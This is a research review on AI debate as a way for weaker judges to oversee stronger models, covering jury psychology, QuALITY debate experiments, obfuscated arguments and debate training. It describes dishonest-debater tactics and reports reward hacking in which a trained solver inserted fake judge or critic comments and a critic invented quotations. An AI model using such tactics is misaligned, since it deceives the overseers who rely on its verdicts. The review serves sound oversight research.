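In *Procedural Justice*, a 1977 review of the group's work, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners expect an advocate to be partisan and discount what the advocate says, but accept the same facts more readily from someone who seems neutral. If so, two AI debaters may protect a judge from the influence of a prior belief better than a single AI that lists the arguments for both answers.

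But reducing bias does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate. In the 1975 article *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, Damaska points out that the case was evenly balanced and had no correct verdict. The students who followed their bias may have been the ones who were right. The students also had no reason to doubt any of the 50 statements, so the experiment resembled closing arguments more than a dispute about evidence. As a better test, Damaska proposed trials about a filmed event, so that researchers could compare the findings with what had happened.

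Both reviews also object that the single-presenter version was a poor imitation of European courts, where the judge questions witnesses directly. That objection matters for choosing between legal systems, but less for AI debate, where the judge often only reads.

In another of the group's experiments, students playing lawyers could buy facts about a case. When only a quarter of the facts favoured their client, students rewarded for winning bought more facts than those rewarded for helping the judge decide accurately. A debater with a weak case may likewise search harder, and the case may then look closer to the judge than it would on the full evidence. Diamond and Zeisel doubt that busy lawyers would put the extra work into their worst cases, but an AI debater doesn't have to divide its time among clients.

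### Competing stories

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened and why, fill the gaps with inferences, and choose the verdict that best fits the story. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes one of their experiments. Participants who voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's evidence than those who voted not guilty, and also claimed to remember statements that nobody had made but that followed from the prosecution's story. Participants who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

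People might remember a story better because they have already chosen it, so Pennington and Hastie (1988) also varied how easy each story was to construct. They played a recorded murder trial to 130 students. Each side's evidence came either in the order of the events (story order) or one witness at a time, much as in the original trial (witness order).

| Prosecution's evidence | Defence's evidence | Voted guilty |
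|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The evidence was the same throughout. The belief-adjustment model cannot explain these differences, because it predicts that the order of a side's own arguments will not matter. In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie found that the story model described people who gave one judgment at the end, while people who rated the case after each block of evidence adjusted their beliefs step by step.

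When both sides used the same order, whether story order or witness order, about 60% of the students voted guilty. Story order is therefore a persuasive tactic that could greatly reduce accuracy if only the false side used it. An honest debater who answers the opponent's points one by one, in the opponent's order, risks presenting their own case in something like witness order.

The story model also implies that a rebuttal may change little if it removes one fact without offering a rival story. The warehouse-fire experiments support this more directly than Pennington and Hastie's studies, which never refuted any of the evidence. There are exceptions, such as an alibi, which can defeat an accusation without naming another culprit. Griffin argues in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* that the story model is incomplete and that trials combine narrative with other methods of inquiry. The model may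 also be of little use for debates about a calculation or a scientific claim, which often have no sequence of events to explain.

### Sensitivity and scepticism

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. If some got through, the Court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect the jury. The contrary evidence often comes from a second expert, whose role resembles an opposing debater's.

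A second expert who teaches jurors to recognise flaws should lower their opinion of flawed research but not of sound research. Psychologists call this sensitivity. If jurors become more doubtful of both, the effect is general scepticism. The table shows the difference with invented ratings, from 0 to 100, of the first expert's research.

| Situation | Sound research | Flawed research | Difference |
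|---|---|---|---|
| No second expert | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Second expert produces sensitivity | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Second expert produces scepticism | 45 | 40 | 5 |

An experiment that used only flawed research would find a fall from 65 to 40 in either case. For example, more mock jurors voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the limits of invalid hair-comparison evidence. The votes shifted in the right direction, but the same criticism might have worked just as well against valid evidence.

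Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) therefore varied the quality of the research as well. Mock jurors read the transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which an expert testified for the defence. Depending on the version, the expert's research was sound, lacked a control group, or had a confound (another difference between conditions that could explain the result). Some jurors read no reply, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert who either criticised the research methods or did not mention them.

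The prosecution's expert increased guilty verdicts whether or not the defence's research was flawed, and whether or not the expert discussed its methods. Levett and Kovera concluded that the jurors had become sceptical of all expert testimony. Verdicts alone could not establish this, because jurors who believed the prosecution's expert would also convict more often. On either interpretation, hearing a specific and correct criticism did not help jurors tell sound research from flawed.

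Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments*, reviews the related experiments. In one, Levett and Kovera (2009) found that jurors in a sexual harassment case rated a study without a control group as less valid when a second expert discussed its methods, but their verdicts did not reflect this. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* similarly reports that participants could tell strong testimony from weak but did not consistently apply the difference to their verdicts. If developers train AI debaters on verdicts alone, a judge's noticing a flaw would not help the training unless it affected the verdict.

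A second expert can undo the benefit of the first expert's testimony. Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod (1995) varied whether an eyewitness had seen a crime under good or bad conditions. Testimony from one memory expert made mock jurors more sensitive to those conditions. When another expert criticised the research behind that testimony, jurors became less sensitive and more sceptical of the eyewitness. In an AI debate, a dishonest debater could try to do the same by attacking a sound method for checking evidence.

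General scepticism may also do more harm in a debate than in a criminal trial. A juror who trusts nobody can acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case, but a debate judge has no default answer. A judge who gives less weight to the evidence from both sides comes closer to guessing.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Jones and Kovera (2015) found that the second expert's testimony did make jurors sensitive to flaws when it included a visual demonstration. The demonstration covered each flaw and showed why it undermined the other expert's conclusion. Jurors may have needed that explanation most, since someone who has never designed an experiment may not know why a missing control group matters.

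### Cross-examination of weak science

A lawyer can also expose a flaw by questioning the expert who made it. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) gave students expert testimony on sexual harassment and varied the construct validity of the expert's research, which is how well it measured what it was supposed to measure. Some students heard a cross-examination about the research methods, and others heard one about the expert's qualifications. Questions about the methods did not help students evaluate the research. The students relied on simpler cues, such as whether other scientists accepted it.

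Austin and Kovera (2015) tested a longer cross-examination and a flaw that was easier to spot, a missing control group. Students who heard detailed questions about the methods rated the sound study higher than the flawed one. Those who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials rated both highly. The first group was therefore sensitive to the study's quality, but the students may have had an advantage over ordinary jurors, because many psychology courses teach the purpose of a control group.

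Austin's own experiment varied how reliable the expert's intelligence test was and whether the expert's study allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence the results. Scientifically informed questions from a lawyer or the judge did not help mock jurors notice either problem. Together, these experiments suggest that cross-examination, even with correct questions, works only when jurors can easily understand the flaw.

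The questioner also has to find the flaw. Austin gave 95 lawyers a summary of similar testimony. They rated the less reliable test lower but did not write questions that would expose its poor reliability. When the flaw was the experimenter's expectations, the lawyers' ratings did not change, but some of them wrote questions about the problem. A capable AI debater might find more flaws than these lawyers did, but it would still have to explain them to the judge.

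An attack on a witness can work without exposing a real flaw. Saul Kassin and colleagues (1990) had a lawyer ask an expert witness a question that attacked the expert's reputation. Mock jurors rated the expert as less credible whether the expert admitted the charge, denied it, or never answered because the lawyer withdrew the question. A dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a reliable source, and a denial might not repair the damage.

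### A strong expert against a weak one

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) came closer to an AI debate by making one side's case better than the other's. In the experiment, 192 students formed 32 juries of six and heard a lawsuit about whether chemicals at work had caused a man's cancer. One expert presented a published, peer-reviewed rat study with a control group and realistic doses, while the other presented an unpublished study with no control group and less realistic doses. The researchers varied which side had the better study and which actor presented it, so neither could explain the results.

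Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials and pay. For half the juries, the cross-examination of the weaker expert also covered the flaws in the study. The jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after discussing the case.

| Cross-examination of the weaker expert | Stronger expert's lead before discussion | Stronger expert's lead after discussion |
|---|---|---|
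| Credentials and pay only | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Credentials, pay and flaws in the study | 0.1 | 1.6 |

After jurors heard about the flaws, discussion raised their opinion of the stronger expert and lowered their opinion of the weaker one. This is sensitivity, since scepticism would have lowered their opinion of both experts. But nobody falsely accused the stronger study of similar flaws, as a dishonest debater probably would.

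The results for whole juries are less encouraging, since only 13 of the 32 agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. About a fifth ran out of time, so roughly as many juries reached the wrong verdict as the right one. This is hard to reconcile with the jurors' private verdicts, which on average favoured the stronger expert both before and after discussion.

Jurors on the right side also seemed more persuasive when they combined their scientific points with remarks about the experts' credentials or pay. The researchers had made these details unrelated to the quality of the research, so the remarks favored the correct side here only because the jurors making them already had the right answer.

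### Experiments with a known answer

In the experiments on expert testimony, the correct verdict was the one the better research supported. Gary Wells and colleagues (1979) had a more direct standard: they staged a theft, so they knew which eyewitnesses had identified the right person. As Austin describes the results, mock jurors believed accurate witnesses more, and inaccurate witnesses less, after leading questions than after non-leading ones. Leading questions suggest an answer, and lawyers commonly use them in cross-examination. They seem to have helped the jurors tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones, but the jurors who heard them were less confident that they could.

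Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, used multiple-choice mathematics problems from a college entrance test. Two participants acted as experts and saw the correct answer. One expert earned money when the remaining participants answered correctly, and the second earned money when they answered wrongly. The remaining participants did not know which expert was which. They had 60 seconds to choose between two answers, winning 50 cents if right and losing 50 cents if wrong.

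Participants who heard from both experts did better than a control group who worked alone. Most of this benefit came from problems on which both experts gave the true answer, even though one of them had a reason to lie. Participants seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth. The debaters in an AI debate could not agree in this way if researchers assigned them opposite answers.

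Another version is more relevant, because the experts always disagreed but could exchange reasons. Participants improved more than when they heard two answers without reasons, so the reasons must have helped. This is clear evidence that people who could not tell whom to trust could still tell good reasons from bad ones. But they could also try to solve the problems themselves and may have been able to check a reason in a few seconds, which a judge who has not read the source material often cannot do.

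### Differences between trials and AI debates

A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, but an AI debater may face no penalty if the judge misses the lie. When Boudreau and McCubbins added a penalty for lying or a chance that someone would verify the statements, the experts were often more truthful and the participants more accurate. Small penalties could work as well as large ones. Trials may therefore produce more honest testimony than debates in which the only penalty is losing.

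Jurors also deliberate, while a debate judge usually decides alone. In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, jurors who had heard about the flaws distinguished between the experts much better after deliberating. A judge who reads the same criticism alone may benefit less from it.

Lawyers differ in skill, so a more skilled lawyer may win with a weaker case. Two copies of one AI model are more evenly matched, which removes some of this unfairness. But equal skill does not help the judge understand a technical flaw, and both copies may be more persuasive than any lawyer in these experiments.

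Finally, researchers usually cannot check a real verdict against the truth. The review *Jury Decision Making* argues that juries generally weigh the evidence well, which is consistent with the poor results with scientific testimony because many trials depend on simpler evidence. But a verdict can be reasonable given the evidence and still be wrong about what happened. AI debate experiments avoid this problem by using questions with known answers.

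## Does rebuttal help judges find the truth in AI debates?

Early experiments suggested that rebuttal does not help judges find the truth. In 2022, people who read arguments for both answers to a question did no better than people who read none, even when each side rebutted the other. In a similar experiment in early 2024, judges chose the correct answer after 88% of AI debates. The later experiment differed in much more than the amount of rebuttal, so the improvement may have had other causes.

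### From no benefit to 88% accuracy

The main experiments of this period all used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions, mostly about long science fiction stories. General knowledge helps little with invented stories. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer option in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could search the story. With the story alone, they were right on 62.5% to 70% of questions, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. They were right on 72% to 74% when they also had the quotations, and on 68% to 72% when they had both the quotations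 and the arguments, so the quotations seemed to help but the arguments did not. In a later survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had worked independently, so neither side had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a rebuttal to each argument. They chose the 16 best judges from a pilot study and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the rebuttals and 72.2% afterwards. These differences were not statistically significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure did not reveal a benefit either.

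Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judges. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them experienced university debaters, took turns debating and judging. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate, but lost points for each extra round.

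Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference is about zero to 21 points. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the people did, and judges rated it low on responding to its opponent. There were only 87 debates and 76 consultancies, so a real ten-point advantage for debate could easily have gone undetected.

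Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive one. The human judges had passed a training phase, and they read three rounds with verified quotations.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Exchange | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | One argument per side | 68–72% | 72–74% with quotations alone |
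| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes per judgment | One argument and one rebuttal per side | 72% | 75% with quotations alone |
| Michael and colleagues, people debating | Quotations only | 2.7 rounds on average | 84% | 74% after consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debating | Quotations only | 3.8 rounds on average | 78% | 80% after consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | 3 rounds | 88% | 78% after consultancy, 60% with no help |

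Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more or less accurate. They ran a tournament among 20 AI debaters with an AI judge, then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The debaters that won more often in the tournament also led the judge to more accurate verdicts. In consultancy, however, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

There is less human evidence on this point, but it supports the same conclusion. Judges were less accurate when weaker models debated than in any experiment with GPT-4 models, though the questions were different. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%, though either change could be due to chance.

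### What made the difference

Because the story was hidden, debate could give judges information they lacked. They had to rely on the debaters, and any genuine quotation was new to them. A judge who can search the story may learn more from a few minutes of searching than from reading two people's opinions of it.

This helps explain why debate beat having no help, but not why it beat consultancy, because the consultants had also read the story and could quote it. In the human sessions run by Michael and colleagues, debates revealed less of the story than consultancies did (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Judges still did better after debates, seemingly because having an opponent improved the choice of evidence.

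The judges' mistakes also suggest that some of the benefit of having an opponent does not come from rebuttal. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key passage out of a dishonest consultant. The figure was 74% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In a debate, the honest side can quote the passage, which may defeat the false answer even if the honest debater never mentions the opponent's argument.

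Verified quotations also matter in themselves. Khan and colleagues removed either the quotations or the arguments from debates that an AI judged. Accuracy fell when the debaters had only arguments, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. It was highest when they had only quotations. Arguments therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, at least with this judge. Human judges may need more explanation than an AI judge of why a quotation matters. But of the 16 human judges Khan and colleagues surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

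Khan and colleagues extended some debates to six rounds, but the AI judges were most accurate after one or two. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5, got clearly worse as the debate went on. The study's human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds.

Some evidence suggests that judges need to see at least one reply. None of the 16 judges in the survey said they usually decided after the first round. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had switched sides and ended the debate immediately. These numbers are harder to interpret without the accuracy of all the judges who stopped early, since many of them may have been right.

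None of these experiments varied the number of rebuttals while keeping the story hidden from human judges. A direct test would give people the same debates with one, two or three rounds, and with or without verified quotations. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 88% would take about 330 verdicts in each condition.

### When the judge can see everything

In many uses of AI debate, the judge will see the whole problem but still struggle with it, because the debaters reason better or know more.

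Kenton and colleagues tested debate using AI judges on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, but it had little or no advantage on mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions with nothing hidden. The number of turns made little difference.

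In other trials, the AI chose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, it persuaded the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but accepted right ones slightly less often. Criticism therefore gave some protection against an AI's honest mistakes, even though the judge was not much more accurate than when answering alone.

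In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which that safeguard works. One AI model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. They measured the judges' performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

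Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three, judges' acceptance rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, 67% to 82% of the judge's correct verdicts included its own check of the solution when there was no critic, but only 16% to 31% did when there was one. The judge had started to summarise the two speakers instead of testing what they said. The experiment cannot show how much each condition matters, because it had only five pairings and two of them met neither condition.

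Elasky and colleagues then removed the later speeches, leaving only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening. The judges' performance did not measurably change, and in the successful pairings 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same.

Rebuttal still helped, because the critic's opening was itself an attack on the solution whenever the critic disagreed. One good attack gave the judge nearly all the benefit, and the replies to it added almost nothing. But the critic was free to agree with correct solutions, and its mistakes were mostly failures to object, so an honest proposer had few false attacks to answer. If the critic had to attack every solution, even correct ones, the proposer's reply might matter much more.

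Debate can also help people when the debaters have no hidden story to draw on. Carro and colleagues gave debaters no private text and no quotation tool, and judges' accuracy still improved, although only to about 58%. Most of the judges knew little about the topics, so the debaters still knew much more than they did, but the judges could not check the debaters' claims. Verified evidence may account for part of the difference between 58% and 88%, but the questions, the debaters and the judges' training also differed, so the difference does not measure how much verified evidence helps.

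### Winning through ambiguity

A debater with a false answer can also survive a correct rebuttal. In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried to design rules that would almost always prevent this (*Writeup*). They had people debate tricky physics questions that required little mathematics, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

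Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true statements within that framework. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack the other side's account than when they presented their own.

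The researchers responded by making each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before, until the judge had only a narrow question to decide. This exposed another problem: debaters could change what a claim meant.

Suppose the question is whether the water level changes when an ice cube floating in a glass of fresh water melts. The level stays the same, but a dishonest debater says that it falls, arguing that the ice pushes aside its own volume of water and then shrinks as it melts. The honest debater objects that part of the cube is above the surface, so it pushes aside less than its full volume. The dishonest debater replies that "its own volume" meant only the part under water.

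That version of the claim is true, but it no longer supports the answer, because the melted ice exactly fills the space the underwater part took up. A judge who misses this may think the dishonest debater has answered the objection.

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to prevent this. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved right after the opponent made a statement, and quote the answer to the judge. The copy answers without access to the objection that came next. In this example, the honest debater would ask whether "volume" included the part above the water. If the answer is yes, the claim is false, and if it is no, the conclusion does not follow. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

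The cross-examination rule suits AI systems well because developers can save a copy of a model's state. People cannot return to an earlier state of mind, so the researchers approximated the rule, for example with teams of two who could not consult each other. They reported that the rule seemed to help, but they had tested it mostly among themselves. This result still needs replication, ideally with outside judges and the same questions debated with and without cross-examination.

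### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination does not help when neither debater knows where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps, and the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false steps.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. The example works as follows, with their two ranges of possible factors increased to 1,000:

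1. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides all the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.
2. The number is the product of two primes, so exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false.
3. The honest debater knows this but cannot say which one. Finding the right range, and then repeating the search inside it, would reveal the factor, which would take far too much computation.
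4. Even if the judge could check individual ranges, checking 50 at random would find the false claim only 5% of the time.

The honest debater can prove that the fast test is reliable, but that proof also has several steps. The dishonest debater can reply that one of the steps must be wrong, without saying which. The judge then sees two complicated arguments, and each debater insists that the other's has an error somewhere.

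Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would succeed. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in its proof should be fairly easy to find, while a factor of RSA-2048 is not. They were more worried about the physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To do this, a debater repeatedly picks a supporting claim that sounds relevant and is probably true if the debater's answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

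A judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. The researchers wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims should be only about 74% sure that they are all true. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to expect this problem with advanced AI. A calculation that is short for an AI system may become impossibly long when every step must be simple enough for a person to judge.

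### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a theoretical solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In earlier versions of debate that broke a problem into parts, the opponent had to pick out the false part. In the new version, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true.

One debater, the prover, divides the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

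In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. Together, these estimates imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to reject the argument. To win, the prover would have to find a claim for which 99.9% is clearly wrong, but it cannot do this reliably because it does not know where the factor is either.

The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that the correct answer has an argument that survives small errors in the estimates. An honest argument that fails if any one of many steps is slightly doubtful may not qualify. The result is also mathematical, so it does not show that people could follow such a debate. A human judge would have to decide whether 99.9% or, say, 99.5% was the better estimate for some narrow claim, and people have little practice making such distinctions.

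### What psychology could have predicted

Research on persuasion gave little reason to expect that rebuttals alone would make judges more accurate. Both sides can use refutational messages, so the small persuasive advantage of these messages should largely cancel out, as it seems to have done in the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues.

The importance of quotations was also predictable from O'Keefe and Hoeken's results on adding evidence. In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, each extra quotation made judges about four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. This effect would not have made judges more accurate if quotations had supported both answers equally well.

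The jury experiments come closest to predicting the results of Elasky and colleagues. Correct criticism of an expert's research often did not help jurors unless they could understand the flaw for themselves. The AI judges likewise benefited from a critic only when they checked what it said, though this similarity does not show that people and AI models fail for the same reasons.

An unanswered attack did a lot of damage in the Dubai experiment, so psychologists would also have expected honest debaters to suffer when they didn't answer attacks. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater left attacks unanswered in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, and chose quotations poorly in 67%.

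Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Research on rebuttal doesn't predict this result, which probably depended on evidence that the judge could trust. The more persuasive debaters used more genuine quotations and longer ones, and a true answer usually has better passages to quote. Khan and colleagues point out that if quotations weren't verified, the dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct. The warehouse-fire experiments suggest that judges would find it hard to disregard the invented version, even after the honest debater correctly denied it.

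The models' training also encouraged honesty, which may have made them worse at defending false answers.

Obfuscated arguments have no close counterpart in these psychology experiments. The experimenters' refutations said exactly what was wrong with a claim, such as that the closet was empty, the firefighters did not exist, or the eyewitness was not wearing glasses. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. A sensible judge should give such a statement little weight from either side, which leaves the longer and more detailed argument unrefuted.

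## Debaters trained to win, and rules that protect the judge

Psychologists usually report how well a tactic works on average. That average is a fair guide for a lawyer or advertiser who writes one message. An AI debater trained on judges' verdicts can do better than the average, because it can learn which versions of a tactic win and use only those.

### Choosing the best of 16 messages

Suppose a tactic adds an average of 0.1 to a debater's log-odds of winning. A judge who was evenly divided would then side with the debater 52.5% of the time, a difference too small for most experiments to detect. But suppose the effect varies from message to message, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Some messages then hurt the debater, and others help it much more than average.

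Now the debater drafts 16 messages and sends the most persuasive. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain is therefore 0.1 + 1.77 × 0.3, or about 0.63, which moves a judge who starts at 50% to about 65%.

| Messages to choose from | Expected gain in log-odds | Chance of winning over an even judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 52.5% |
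| 4 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 16 | 0.63 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1.07 | 74% |

These inputs are invented but plausible. Khan and colleagues also had debaters choose from 16 versions of each speech. The range of effects O'Keefe and Hoeken found for two-sided messages implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, although some of that variation comes from topics and audiences, which a debater can't choose.

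The calculation assumes the debater can predict exactly how the judge will respond. If its predictions correlate at only 0.5 with the real effects, it gets half the benefit of selection, and a judge who is otherwise evenly split sides with it about 59% of the time. Training should improve these predictions, since every verdict is evidence about what persuades the judge.

Selection doesn't necessarily make judges less accurate. If both debaters select equally well, accuracy in the running example stays at about 60%. Accuracy falls when the false side has more to choose from, perhaps because it is free to invent things. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for the false side and 0.3 for the true side, accuracy drops to about 51%. If those two numbers are swapped, it rises to about 68%. The results of Khan and colleagues look more like the swapped case, probably because of the verified quotations.

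Arcadia Alignment, a research group, measured selection directly in 2026, with an AI judge. For each of 28 problems in programming, visual reasoning and formal mathematics, a model wrote 50 solutions, and the judge estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the model submitted the judge's favourite out of *n* random draws from the 50. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 50 (highest), the chance of submitting the one ranked *k* is:

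(*k*/50)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/50)^*n*

The top-ranked solution has a 2% chance of appearing in one draw, an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten, and a 33% chance in twenty. Stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles. On the programming problems, it made the judge more likely to approve the solution, even though the solution was less likely to be correct.

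When a critic attacked each solution before the judge scored it, accuracy on the programming problems no longer fell. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference. Adding a reply from the solver helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the mathematics. These results are preliminary because there were so few problems, but they suggest that even an untrained opponent can limit the damage from selection.

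### What debaters learn when the judge sets the reward

Training can lead a model to write new messages, whereas selection can only find ones it might already write. The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues show how far training can change what a model writes when a weaker AI model is the judge.

They first trained a solver with no critic. As training went on, the judge approved more of its solutions, but fewer were correct. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The solver's most common trick was to add comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

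Adding a critic that trained alongside the solver prevented most of this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain is small, but more usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic and later dropped without it. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

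The critic was less honest than the solver. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

Even with the limits, the critic stopped following its instruction to acknowledge when a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often accepted these claims.

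Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate. Replies had added almost nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but their critic had not learned to attack every solution.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers. It quickly learned to tell good solutions from bad ones when that was its only task, but learned much more slowly when it had to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that it may have been hard to get the judge to change its verdict. Recognizing the correct answer was therefore not enough to convince the judge, even for a critic trained only to get the judge to accept that answer.

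The solver's ability to please the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill. Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be because a judge makes the same mistakes on every question, while each problem needs different mathematics. If human judges also repeat their mistakes, a debater could learn to exploit them on easy questions and then do so on important ones.

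Kenton and colleagues describe the result of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) as less reassuring. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking grew worse. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training. Both experiments show that a solver can improve while its critic becomes less honest. That may be acceptable if developers only want the solutions, but it would be a serious problem if they also relied on the verdicts.

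Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. As Carro and colleagues describe this argument, a debate design has to withstand the worst claims a debater could find, and good average results don't show that it will. The human experiments on AI debate mostly measured average results, using debaters that hadn't been trained on the judges' verdicts.

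All these training results come from experiments with AI judges. A person would probably not mistake a debater's comment for their own verdict, and people judged more accurately than AI models in every format that Khan and colleagues tested. But people would have other weaknesses. And if developers trained a model to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, a debater could learn to exploit both the human errors the model had copied and the errors it made on its own.

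### Five ways to protect the judge

Researchers have proposed several remedies for errors in human judgment. Few of them have tried these on people judging AI debates.

| Remedy | Psychological effect it addresses | Trial with people judging AI debates |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Biased assimilation of evidence | Apparently none |
| Checklists and structured criteria | Reliance on quick impressions and style | Apparently none |
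| Warnings about tactics | Persuasion by style | Apparently none, though one experiment asked judges afterwards what they had noticed |
| Word limits | Persuasion by length, and limited attention | Common, but as a fixed rule with no comparison group |
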